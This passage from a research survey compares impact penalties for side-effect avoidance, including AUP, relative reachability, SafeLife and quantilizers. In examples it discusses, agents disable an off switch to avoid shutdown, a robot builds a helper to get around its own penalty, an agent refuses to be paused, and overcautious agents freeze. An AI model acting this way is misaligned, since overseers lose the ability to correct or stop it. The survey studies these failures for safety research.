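The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both add to the penalty. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, which can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), then multiply the result by λ and subtract it from the task reward.

Suppose Alice's robot has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, keeping the floor clean and fetching things from a locked cupboard. If it does nothing now, it could still earn 10 on each, so penalties are divided by the total, 30. Breaking the vase would reduce the flower goal to 0 and, because of the shards, the floor goal to 8. The changes add up to 12, which gives a scaled penalty of 0.4. With λ at 0.5, the robot would lose 0.2 of its reward. Picking up a key it does not need would raise the cupboard goal from 10 to 16, and the robot would lose 0.1 because gains are penalised too.

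AUP can penalise breaking the third vase as much as breaking the first, or more. If each of the three auxiliary goals is to keep one vase whole, every breakage removes one goal completely, so the penalty before scaling is the same each time. That penalty is then divided by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which shrinks as vases break, so the scaled penalty is 1/3 for the first vase, 1/2 for the second and 1 for the third. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state. The main difference is that relative reachability counts only losses.

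Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested checking whether switching on the AI made much expected difference to any of a large set of utility functions. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is similar, but it measures how well the agent itself could do on each goal.

In most of their experiments, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. Five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. For instance, a crate stuck in a corner hinders any goal that involves moving it. Their grids were very small, but Turner later tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the same penalty.

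### Why AUP penalises gains in ability

An impact penalty may need to count an agent's gains in ability as well as its losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent whose designers are about to shut it down to correct its objective. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to achieve anything. If it hides or disables its off-switch, its ability to achieve almost every goal is greater than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

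The one-step comparison is not enough here either. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, as in their experiments. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. A rollout in which the agent does nothing until the shutdown gives the full difference of 250.

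The same reasoning connects impact with power, the ability to achieve many different goals. Staying switched on, holding more money or controlling more machines would help with nearly any goal, so AUP should penalise all of them heavily. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as part of a search for agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own initiative, even if they are not fully aligned with human interests. The designer would not need to know everything people value, as long as people could still correct the agent.

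Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested limiting an agent's "empowerment", which measures how much its choices could determine the future state. Turner and colleagues object that this measure depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising a fall in empowerment would miss some side effects. For example, an agent that breaks a vase loses access to the state where the vase is intact, but if it gains access to another state, its empowerment can stay the same.

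Counting gains in the penalty can also discourage the agent from making welcome changes. Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat the choice between counting only losses and counting all changes as a separate design decision, and either option can be used with AUP or relative reachability.

### How the combinations performed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in four grid worlds. Two are the conveyor belt worlds, and in the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to one side and can still move it afterwards. The fourth world has an off switch that the agent can disable. The table shows what, if anything, the agent did wrong.

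| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Sushi belt | Relative reachability and AUP | Takes the sushi | Good | Good |
| Vase belt | Unreachability | Good | Puts the vase back if γ is below 1 | Good |
| Vase belt | Relative reachability | Good | Puts the vase back, unless γ is 1 and only losses count | Good |
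| Vase belt | AUP | Good | Puts the vase back; mixed results if only losses count | Good |
| Box | Unreachability | Box in corner | Box in corner | Box in corner |
| Box | Relative reachability and AUP | Good | Good | Good |
| Off switch | Unreachability | Good | Good | Not tested |
| Off switch | Relative reachability and AUP | Good | Disables the switch if only losses count | Not tested |

With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can never restore that state, which keeps the penalty at its maximum throughout. *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that it then works like a penalty for moving, and is the same whether or not the agent touches the sushi. Unreachability fails the box test because both ways of pushing the box are irreversible. The agent has to be on the other side of the box to push it back, so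 it can never restore the exact starting state.

In the vase and conveyor belt example, relative reachability with the inaction baseline avoids offsetting when γ is 1 and only losses of reachability are penalised. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. When γ is below 1, taking the vase off makes states in which it is broken slightly harder to reach, and the resulting small penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back.

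Overall, the best combinations were relative reachability or AUP with the stepwise baseline, and relative reachability with γ at 1 and the baseline of inaction since the start. These results show which incentives each design creates under favourable conditions, because the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty in each world, the researchers also tried eight penalty weights and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by a standard hidden from the agent, which a designer could do only if they already knew the right behaviour.

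Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds, changing one part of AUP at a time. The full method succeeded in all five. The agent put the rescued vase back when the baseline was inaction since the start, and it blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. It disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only losses, or when it learned without rollouts. Relative reachability in its 2018 form failed on both the vase and the switch, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes. So in these small worlds, AUP's advantage came mainly from those two choices.

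### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" (2020) starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people will want other things done in the same place later. If the agent breaks the vase, no later task can involve putting flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for leaving future tasks possible:

extra reward = β · D · (1/n) Σ reach(s, z)

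Each possible future task is to reach one state z, and all n states are equally likely to be the goal. The weight β sets how much future tasks count. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, as if the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

In the room with three vases, with γ in the reach function set to 1, the average is 1 when all the vases are whole and falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as they break one by one. Each figure is 1 minus the corresponding relative reachability penalty.

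In this basic form, the reward encourages interference. If a cat is about to break a vase, or a customer is about to eat some sushi, the agent can keep more future tasks possible by stopping them. The paper gives the first formal definition of this incentive. An extra reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

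To remove the incentive, the paper introduces a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. The real agent earns credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the task's goal. In a deterministic world, this replaces reach(s, z) with the smaller of reach(s, z) and reach(s′, z). If the cat would have broken one vase anyway, the reference agent can reach only four of the eight states. The average then cannot exceed 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by stopping the cat. The paper proves that in a deterministic world this version never creates an interference incentive and produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline.

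The experiments compared this method with rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state. The reversibility reward kept the agent from breaking a vase it could walk around, but made no difference in the box world or in puzzles where the agent had to collect coins from among boxes. These tasks required some irreversible action, after which the agent could no longer earn any of the reward and had no reason to avoid further damage. When the researchers used a baseline and could calculate the future-task reward exactly, the agent caused no side effects and did not interfere with the sushi.

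In the largest puzzle, with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural network that estimated the reward reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04 per run. In the sushi world, agents that used the estimate interfered an average of 0.05 times per run when there was a baseline and 0.64 times when there was none.

The proof about interference does not extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not intervene when the person is going to knock the vase over, and should not break it itself when the person is not. A baseline that averages over both cases cannot distinguish them, so the baseline has to be what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but according to the paper it is unclear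 how to do this outside a simulation.

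## How well do impact penalties work, and where do they fail?

Researchers first compared impact penalties in grid worlds with a few dozen states and usually one side effect, which the designer had deliberately included. A penalty that passes such a test may still fail where there are many things to damage and the damage can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for testing agents under those conditions.

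### SafeLife and its green cells

SafeLife runs on the rules of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays the same. Some patterns never change, but adding or removing a single cell can make a pattern collapse or spread across the board.

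The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy live cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue area, one for each red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. The board also contains green patterns, which don't affect the score and serve the same purpose as Alice's vase. Some levels also have "spawners", which keep producing yellow cells at random.

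To score side effects, the program runs a copy of the level without the agent for the same number of steps and compares the green cells on the two boards. The score, which is zero at best, is roughly the work needed to rearrange one set of green cells into the other, so a pattern that has shifted by one square adds little compared with one that has been destroyed. The agent never receives this score in training, because Wainwright and Eckersley would regard that as cheating.

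Agents trained only for points became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as they stopped blundering about, but did not fall further as their skill improved.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty, which subtracts λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. On still boards where the agent had to remove red cells, a λ of 1 cut the damage to green patterns from 27% of the possible maximum to 19%, while the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%. The penalty backfired on boards with spawners, which produce new yellow cells. Each new cell counts as a change from the starting state, so with λ at 0.5 the agent destroyed them, and disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green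 patterns.

### AUP on the same boards

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) on SafeLife. A SafeLife board has billions of states, too many for the state-by-state calculations used in the original AUP experiments, so the paper used neural networks to estimate the penalty.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random while one network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal, whatever it represented. Over the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could do on that goal from any position. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its points minus the AUP penalty. The researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent could learn the task before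 the penalty became severe.

For each of the four tasks, the researchers usually generated four sets of 8 boards. They repeated the training from several random starting points. Training took 5 million steps in total for most tasks and 6 million for the one with the most green cells. The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty, and the simple penalty with AUP.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward against the unpenalised agent's | Simple penalty against AUP |
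|---|---|---|---|
| Fill blue areas, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Fill blue areas, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Fill blue areas, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty limited side effects well in the first three tasks because nothing on those boards changes unless the agent changes it, so penalising every change is nearly the same as penalising damage to green cells. The agent earned less reward, however, because the penalty also discouraged harmless changes, such as pushing a crate out of the way. AUP penalised moving a crate only slightly, since the agent could push it back.

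Surprisingly, the agents earned more points with a penalty than without one. A penalty cannot improve on the best possible policy for points, but these agents had not found it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty sped up learning by acting as a hint. If so, the advantage might vanish for agents that learn the task thoroughly.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 27.8% figure. In a second batch of runs with the same task and settings but newly generated boards, AUP's side effects were just over half the unpenalised agent's. The researchers tested agents on their training boards, and side effects tended to rise as the number of boards grew. AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent when every episode took place on a new board.

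Other results were harder to explain. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, even though extra goals had helped in the original small grids. With a penalty weight λ of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent that stops acting does no harm in SafeLife, but it could cause a crash if it were driving a car on a winding road. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that, with the stepwise baseline, an agent might let go of the wheel as the least disruptive option. Lindner and colleagues point out that moving the baseline back to the start of the run doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver at full speed. Inaction rollouts have a similar flaw. They penalize a jump as if the agent would then do nothing to control its landing.

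Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy to replace inaction, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone uses impact penalties for continuous control. In a related approach, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its penalty on how often an action does harm relative to a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. In medicine, for instance, the penalty might compare surgery with a less invasive treatment. But the method needs a defined outcome, such as the patient's quality of life, so the designer must already know what kind of harm to look for.

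Inaction can also harm a person who needs help. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal quickly. In one level, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the shortest path.

Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to get past, accidentally freeing the person inside in 98.7% of episodes. The researchers then added a side-effect penalty that, like AUP's, relies on randomly generated rewards. With this penalty, the vat survived in almost every episode, but the agent rescued the person in just 0.3%. Rescues rose to 99.8% only when they added a separate empathy term, which uses the agent's own experience of getting stuck in vats to estimate how badly off the person is.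 With both terms, the agent still left an empty vat intact in 99.2% of episodes. The penalty alone had protected the vat and left the person trapped because it contained nothing about the person.

### When every action looks large

In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until the whole state is different. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, which changes the weather some weeks later. Almost everything the robot does then has an enormous impact when measured against a baseline of inaction. A large penalty weight λ keeps the robot still, but a λ small enough to let it move may also be too small to stop it from doing something that causes a hurricane.

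Lindner and colleagues observe that this problem gets worse as agents become more skilled, because an agent with an excellent model of physics can foresee more of the differences its actions make. The problem is less serious when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, because an agent can do most jobs without them. It is more serious when ordinary movement has such effects, since most jobs require the agent to move.

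Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse features help only in part, since a city's weather is a fairly coarse feature too. Their comparison of probabilities is more promising because next month's weather is about equally uncertain whether or not the robot crosses the room, so the two sets of probabilities hardly differ. SafeLife's scoring similarly averages over 1,000 later states of each board. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working impact penalty that used this idea.

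### Good changes, bad changes and the penalty weight

Lindner and colleagues' next example is a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for output and loses some for each tonne of waste. If one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another gives the same output but releases three tonnes of oxygen, the controller will choose the poison. No value of λ corrects this, because raising λ only widens the gap between the two penalties, until eventually the controller shuts the plant down. The same penalty would discourage a controller that could remove carbon dioxide from the air for free.

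A designer can repair the example by counting only toxic waste, or by choosing auxiliary goals for AUP that reflect what people value. But that brings back some of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. Even so, a penalty that needs a little information about values could still save a lot of effort, because listing the toxic chemicals is much easier than writing down everything people want from a chemical plant.

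Even with a good impact measure, the range of useful values for the penalty weight λ can be narrow. Suppose a useful plan earns 1 and has an impact of 2, while a harmful plan earns 1.45 and has an impact of 3. The agent prefers the useful plan to doing nothing only if λ is below 0.5, and to the harmful plan only if λ is above 0.45. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something. If they start at 1 and go down in steps of 0.2, the agent does nothing at 0.6 and carries out the harmful plan at 0.4. Lindner and colleagues warn that such tuning can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

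The timing of an impact penalty matters as well as its size. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects without disturbing others nearby. With no penalty for disturbance, the arm succeeded in 84.1% of trials, including 35.8% in which it disturbed nothing. When the penalty applied from the start of training, those figures fell to 18.4% and 10.1%. Clean successes became rarer because the arm seldom learned the task. *RLVP* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "inaction trap". The researchers in the 2021 study also tried adding the penalty after the arm had learned the task, an approach similar to the gradual increase in λ on SafeLife.

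### Helpers outside the penalty

A capable agent might also avoid AUP's penalty by building a helper, because AUP measures only the agent's own abilities. Suppose Alice's robot builds a second robot and programs it to stand aside whenever the first one pursues an auxiliary goal, and otherwise to reach the purple door by any means. The first robot's measured abilities barely change while it builds the helper, so the penalty is small. The first robot then does nothing while the helper breaks whatever is in the way. Its penalty is zero at each of these steps, because the stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing.

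A different baseline closes part of this loophole. If the penalty compares the state of the house, instead of the robot's abilities, with what it would have been had the robot done nothing since the start, the broken vases count no matter which machine broke them. However, this baseline can bring back the incentive for offsetting. AUP still has the loophole even with this baseline, because the helper can become powerful without adding to what the first robot could achieve.

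Designers could instead penalise the robot for becoming better able to do its main task, on the theory that a useful helper would increase that ability. But if the robot pauses for one step, it can still finish the helper one step later, so each step of building shows almost no gain over doing nothing. This version would also stop protecting vases that are irrelevant to the task. Penalising gains in anyone's ability would fail too, because it would give the robot a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

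The argument rests on worked examples, not experiments, and it assumes an agent that can plan around its own penalty. SafeLife's agents could not do this, so their results are not evidence for or against the argument. An agent that can write and launch its own software would not need to assemble a robot to get around its penalty.

### Experiments since SafeLife

AUP's focus on the agent's own abilities also limits how well it protects people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task reward preserve the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that the people around it need. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies what happens to a bystander when an AI system helps somebody else. It notes that research on side effects has mostly studied passive things, such as broken objects.

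Some researchers have therefore tried to build human abilities into the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rewards an agent for managing people's power to reach their own goals, and tests this in a grid world. It lists some awkward possible consequences, such as the agent sometimes refusing to be paused because a pause would reduce that power. A related paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still leaves to future work the algorithms for worlds too large to calculate exactly.

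Impact penalties are also harder to apply to groups of machines. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers robots, such as those in a warehouse, that do little or no harm alone but cause side effects when they work at the same time. Penalizing each robot's separate impact would miss these effects, so the method applies one penalty to the group and divides it by considering, for each robot, what would have happened if that robot had behaved differently.

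In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) tested a rule much like SafeLife's simple penalty. A simulated robot received no reward if it moved any object that its instructions did not name. The rule failed on a drawer task because successful attempts also nudged neighbouring drawers. *CriticHack* got better results by copying the simulation after each attempt, returning the unnamed objects in the copy to their starting positions, and having the reward model score an image of the result. The robot then gained nothing by moving the wrong object, but was not penalised for it either. In one block-stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the trained robot no longer stacked the wrong object. This method requires a simulator in which objects can be put back. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) drops the neutral measure of impact and has the robot learn its penalty from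 people.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the theory of AUP beyond what experiments have covered, to agents that see only part of their environment. It also makes AUP one of five separate objectives for an agent that accepts human correction.

None of these experiments used a general impact measure to train a model on the scale of today's leading systems. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which applies an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents when they choose actions, rather than during training. It adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, during use, raising it after each harmful outcome and lowering it after safe ones. Designers therefore don't have to guess λ in advance, but somebody has to notice the harm before λ can rise.

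## How should harm be weighed against the task?

An impact penalty weighs harm against task reward, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of harm. Designers can also limit harm without setting such a rate. The table compares four rules, where B is a plan's task reward and H is the harm it does.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise B − λH | Each unit of harm costs λ units of task reward |
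| Harm budget | Maximise B, subject to H ≤ C | Do the task as well as possible with no more than C units of harm |
| Priority with slack | Minimise H, subject to B ≥ B* − δ | Do as little harm as possible, but stay within δ of the best available task reward, B* |
| Ratio cap | Maximise B, subject to H ≤ kB | Do the task as well as possible, with at most k units of harm per unit of task reward |

### One choice under four rules

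Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and does 4 units of harm, or a careful route, which earns 8 and does none. Under the penalty rule, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ, so the robot chooses the careful route once λ exceeds 0.5. That threshold is the reward the robot would give up (2) divided by the harm it would avoid (4). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses the same fraction to calculate how large λ must be before an agent always falls back on its safe default.

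If the careful route earns only 5, the threshold rises to 1.25, so a robot with λ at 0.5 takes the fast route. A robot with a slack of 2 also takes the fast route, because the careful route earns 5 less than the best route. A robot with a budget of 3 must still take the careful route.

The final option to add is a rescue worth 100 that does 4 units of harm, such as breaking down a door to reach an injured person. It scores 98 under the penalty rule, and the slack rule now excludes anything worth less than 98, so both rules choose the rescue. The budget forbids it, however much it is worth.

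| Rule | Careful route earns 8 | Careful route earns 5 | Rescue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Either route | Fast | Rescue |
| Budget of 3 | Careful | Careful | Careful |
| Slack of 2 | Careful | Fast | Rescue |
| Ratio cap of 0.1 | Careful | Careful | Rescue |

Of the four rules, the ratio cap is the closest to the balancing step in the legal test of proportionality, but it compares the harm with the plan's whole benefit rather than with the extra benefit gained by doing the harm. If the robot could carry out the rescue harmlessly for a reward of 99, the cap would still let it do 4 units of harm for one extra unit of reward. Under the penalty and slack rules, the robot would choose the harmless rescue.

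### When a penalty matches a budget

A designer who knows all the options can often choose a λ that leads to the same choice as a budget. With the original two routes, any λ above 0.5 leads to the same choice as a budget of 3. Lindner and colleagues describe λ in this role as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which a penalty and a limit have the same solution.

The λ needed to match the budget depends on what other options are available. Once the careful route earns 5, λ has to exceed 1.25 to have the same effect as the budget, and once the rescue is possible it has to exceed 95/4, or 23.75. A budget keeps the same limit on harm however much reward is at stake, but a penalty allows additional harm whenever it earns more than λ per unit. A λ that kept harm low in testing can therefore allow much more of it in a setting where the tasks are worth more.

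Sometimes no λ leads to the same choice as a harm budget. Suppose there is no rescue, but there is also a medium route that earns 6 and does 3 units of harm. With a budget of 3, the agent takes the medium route. Under the penalty rule it never does, because the fast route scores higher whenever λ is below 4, and the careful route, which earns 5, scores higher whenever λ is above 1/3.

In reinforcement learning, a budget usually takes the form of a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the ordinary description of states, actions and rewards. Many algorithms limit the expected sum of discounted costs. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) points out that low costs in some states can compensate for high costs in others, so this limit doesn't make every state safe.

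A limit on expected harm also allows single trips to exceed it. The robot could randomly take the fast route three-quarters of the time and the careful route otherwise. Its expected harm would be exactly 3 and its expected reward 8.75, higher than the medium route's, but every fast trip would still do 4 units of harm. Discounting weakens the limit too. With γ at 0.99, 4 units of harm that occur 30 steps later count as 2.96, so the robot could take the fast route every time. To keep every trip within the limit, the designer must constrain the actual harm done on each one.

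A designer could instead make λ so large that a violation never improves the agent's total score. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) tunes a similar weight so that a run that stays safe forever always scores higher than one with a violation. A smaller margin between these scores makes the agent more aggressive. The paper tunes the weight separately for each task, as one would expect if the right weight depends on the task's rewards.

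### Putting the task first, with slack

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed the slack rule for agents that discover side effects only after deployment. The agent learns a penalty function from feedback and then plans again, with the task as its first objective and avoiding harm as its second. The objectives are ranked partly because they may have different units, such as minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. The designer sets the slack in the task's units and never has to convert between the two.

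To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, the agent solves the task once with every action allowed and once with every harmful action forbidden, then takes the difference in expected reward. For the two routes, the slack is 2 if the careful route earns 8, and 5 if it earns 5. If the task can't be done without harmful actions, no amount of slack avoids all harm, and the user has to decide how much performance to give up.

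The agent also has to spread the slack over a run. The journal version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), allows each action to fall short of the best one by at most (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. With the paper's γ of 0.95, this limit is a twentieth of the slack, and the discounted shortfalls can never add up to more than δ. The limit on each step is stricter than a limit of δ on the total loss. A robot with a slack of 2 could lose only 0.1 at any one step, so it could not take a careful route that lost the full 2 at a single fork.

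They tested the method on small grids. In one task, an agent pushed a box to a goal and could dirty a rug on the way. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles, and each slow move had twice the cost of a fast one. The calculated slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. As the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, harm tended to fall, while the cost of the task barely changed. When every path for the box crossed a rug, they set the slack at 15% themselves, and the agent could reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

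They also compared slack with a weighted penalty adapted from relative reachability. The penalty performed poorly when the agent had to learn which actions were harmful, but it sometimes matched the best possible result when the agent had perfect information about harm. In these tests, the weighted penalty seems to have been more sensitive than slack to errors in what the agent had learned about harm.

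One weakness of slack is that the agent will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that could reduce the expected harm penalty to 3 with a slack of 25%, but uses 50% to reduce it to zero. Many users would prefer to stop at 25%.

The opposite problem, that the method can allow too much harm, is more serious. If the fast route did 400 units of harm instead of 4, a robot with a slack of 2 would still take it when the careful route earned 5, because the careful route would give up more reward than the slack allows. In their earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it puts the task first. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to teams of agents but still puts the task first.

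People can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the available options. In the 2022 paper, a person also rearranges the surroundings, such as by removing the rug before the robot pushes the box across the room. The person picks the change that most reduces harm after subtracting the cost of the change, which applies a penalty rule to the person's own work.

### Putting low impact first

Nayebi reverses the order. The assistant's first objective is to defer to people, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (the AUP objective) and, last, doing the task. Under this ranking, the robot would refuse the rescue if a harmless alternative existed, however valuable the rescue was.

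Nayebi imitates strict priority with ordinary weights, which is possible because the task reward has a limit. Suppose the task reward always lies between −1 and 1, so an agent can gain at most 2 from it. If every action that counts as irreversible has an impact of at least 0.01, weighting impact more than 200 times as heavily as the task ensures that no task reward can justify such an action. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an upper limit on the task score for the same reason.

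These weights give an exact guarantee for a single decision. Over many decisions, Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The proof requires the safety margin at each step to exceed a bound on everything the agent could gain later, including rewards for future deference and honesty. Low impact has the smallest weight of the four safety objectives, so by the paper's formulas this condition can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward at the next step less than a ninth as much as the same reward now, whereas simulated agents in this field usually have a γ of 0.95 or more. Nayebi leaves adapting the weights to a γ near 1 for future work.

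### Adjusting caution after each loss

Instead of fixing λ in advance, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, start from any value and correct it after each decision. Written for a penalty weight, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful decision with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless decisions cancel one harmful decision, so λ holds steady when one decision in 20 does harm, which is the 5% target.

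The guarantee follows from adding up the corrections. After T decisions,

average loss = α + (final λ − first λ) / (ηT)

If some level of caution is enough to stop the losses, λ cannot keep rising, because it falls once it passes that level. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary has arranged.

The average loss can be much higher than the target early on. If λ starts at zero and has to reach 0.5, as with the original two routes, the average loss over the first 100 decisions could be as high as 11%. If some choices require a λ of 23.75, the formula gives no useful limit for the first 250 decisions.

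Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, using the recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. A robot with no penalty crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and one with a fixed high penalty never arrived. With the adjustable penalty, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at the three larger step sizes. At the smallest step size, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. In the collision-free runs, the robot still came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person, because the two-metre target applied only to the average distance. In a factory simulation, the rule kept failed grasps at or below 5% by adjusting the speed of a conveyor belt.

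*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied the rule to a language model playing text adventure games. Five weaker models scored each option for qualities such as honesty and fairness, and the penalty measured how far those scores differed from those of the least harmful option. The loss counted only violations the agent could have avoided. In one game, the agent committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of steps with no penalty and 12.7% with a target of 15%, and it earned about the same reward in both cases. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the average reward fell from 54 to 39.5. The paper attributes the overshoot of the 5% target to the short runs of 100 steps.

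The guarantee covers only the average observed loss. If half of all harmful outcomes go unreported at random, a controller that holds the reported rate at 5% allows a true rate of 10%. Even with full reporting, a 5% limit permits 500 harmful decisions in every 10,000, regardless of who is harmed. Lekeufack and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much of the task gets done.

The method is particularly poorly suited to rare catastrophes, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. A long run of safe decisions lowers λ, so the agent is least cautious after a quiet period. In the example above, 100 harmless decisions would lower λ by 0.5, enough to switch the robot from the careful route to the fast one. The method also needs a safe fallback, but stopping is not always safe, since pedestrians in the crossing tests sometimes walked into robots that had stopped.

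### Optimising less

All of these rules need some measure of harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, that doesn't need one. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by task score. A maximiser would take the top action, but a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10%.

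This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of copying the distribution. If one human plan in 1,000 would cause a disaster, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100 decisions, whereas a maximiser might cause one every time. The same limit gives some protection against the agent building a more dangerous helper, provided people rarely do this.

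Quantilizers give little protection against common harms. If people take the fast route 20% of the time, the top 10% of choices are all fast routes, and the robot always takes one. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly over repeated decisions. For example, if a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row and the quantilizer makes each ten times as likely, the disaster becomes 100 times as likely.

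*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) takes a similar approach with agents that aim for a target level instead of the maximum. It suggests choosing at random among the adequate actions, since few of them are likely to be unusually harmful.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee also depends on what the task score leaves out. The guarantee holds if the omitted effects are harms, or benefits of limited size. If omitted benefits can be unlimited, they can cancel out equally large harms in the average human performance, and the guarantee no longer holds.

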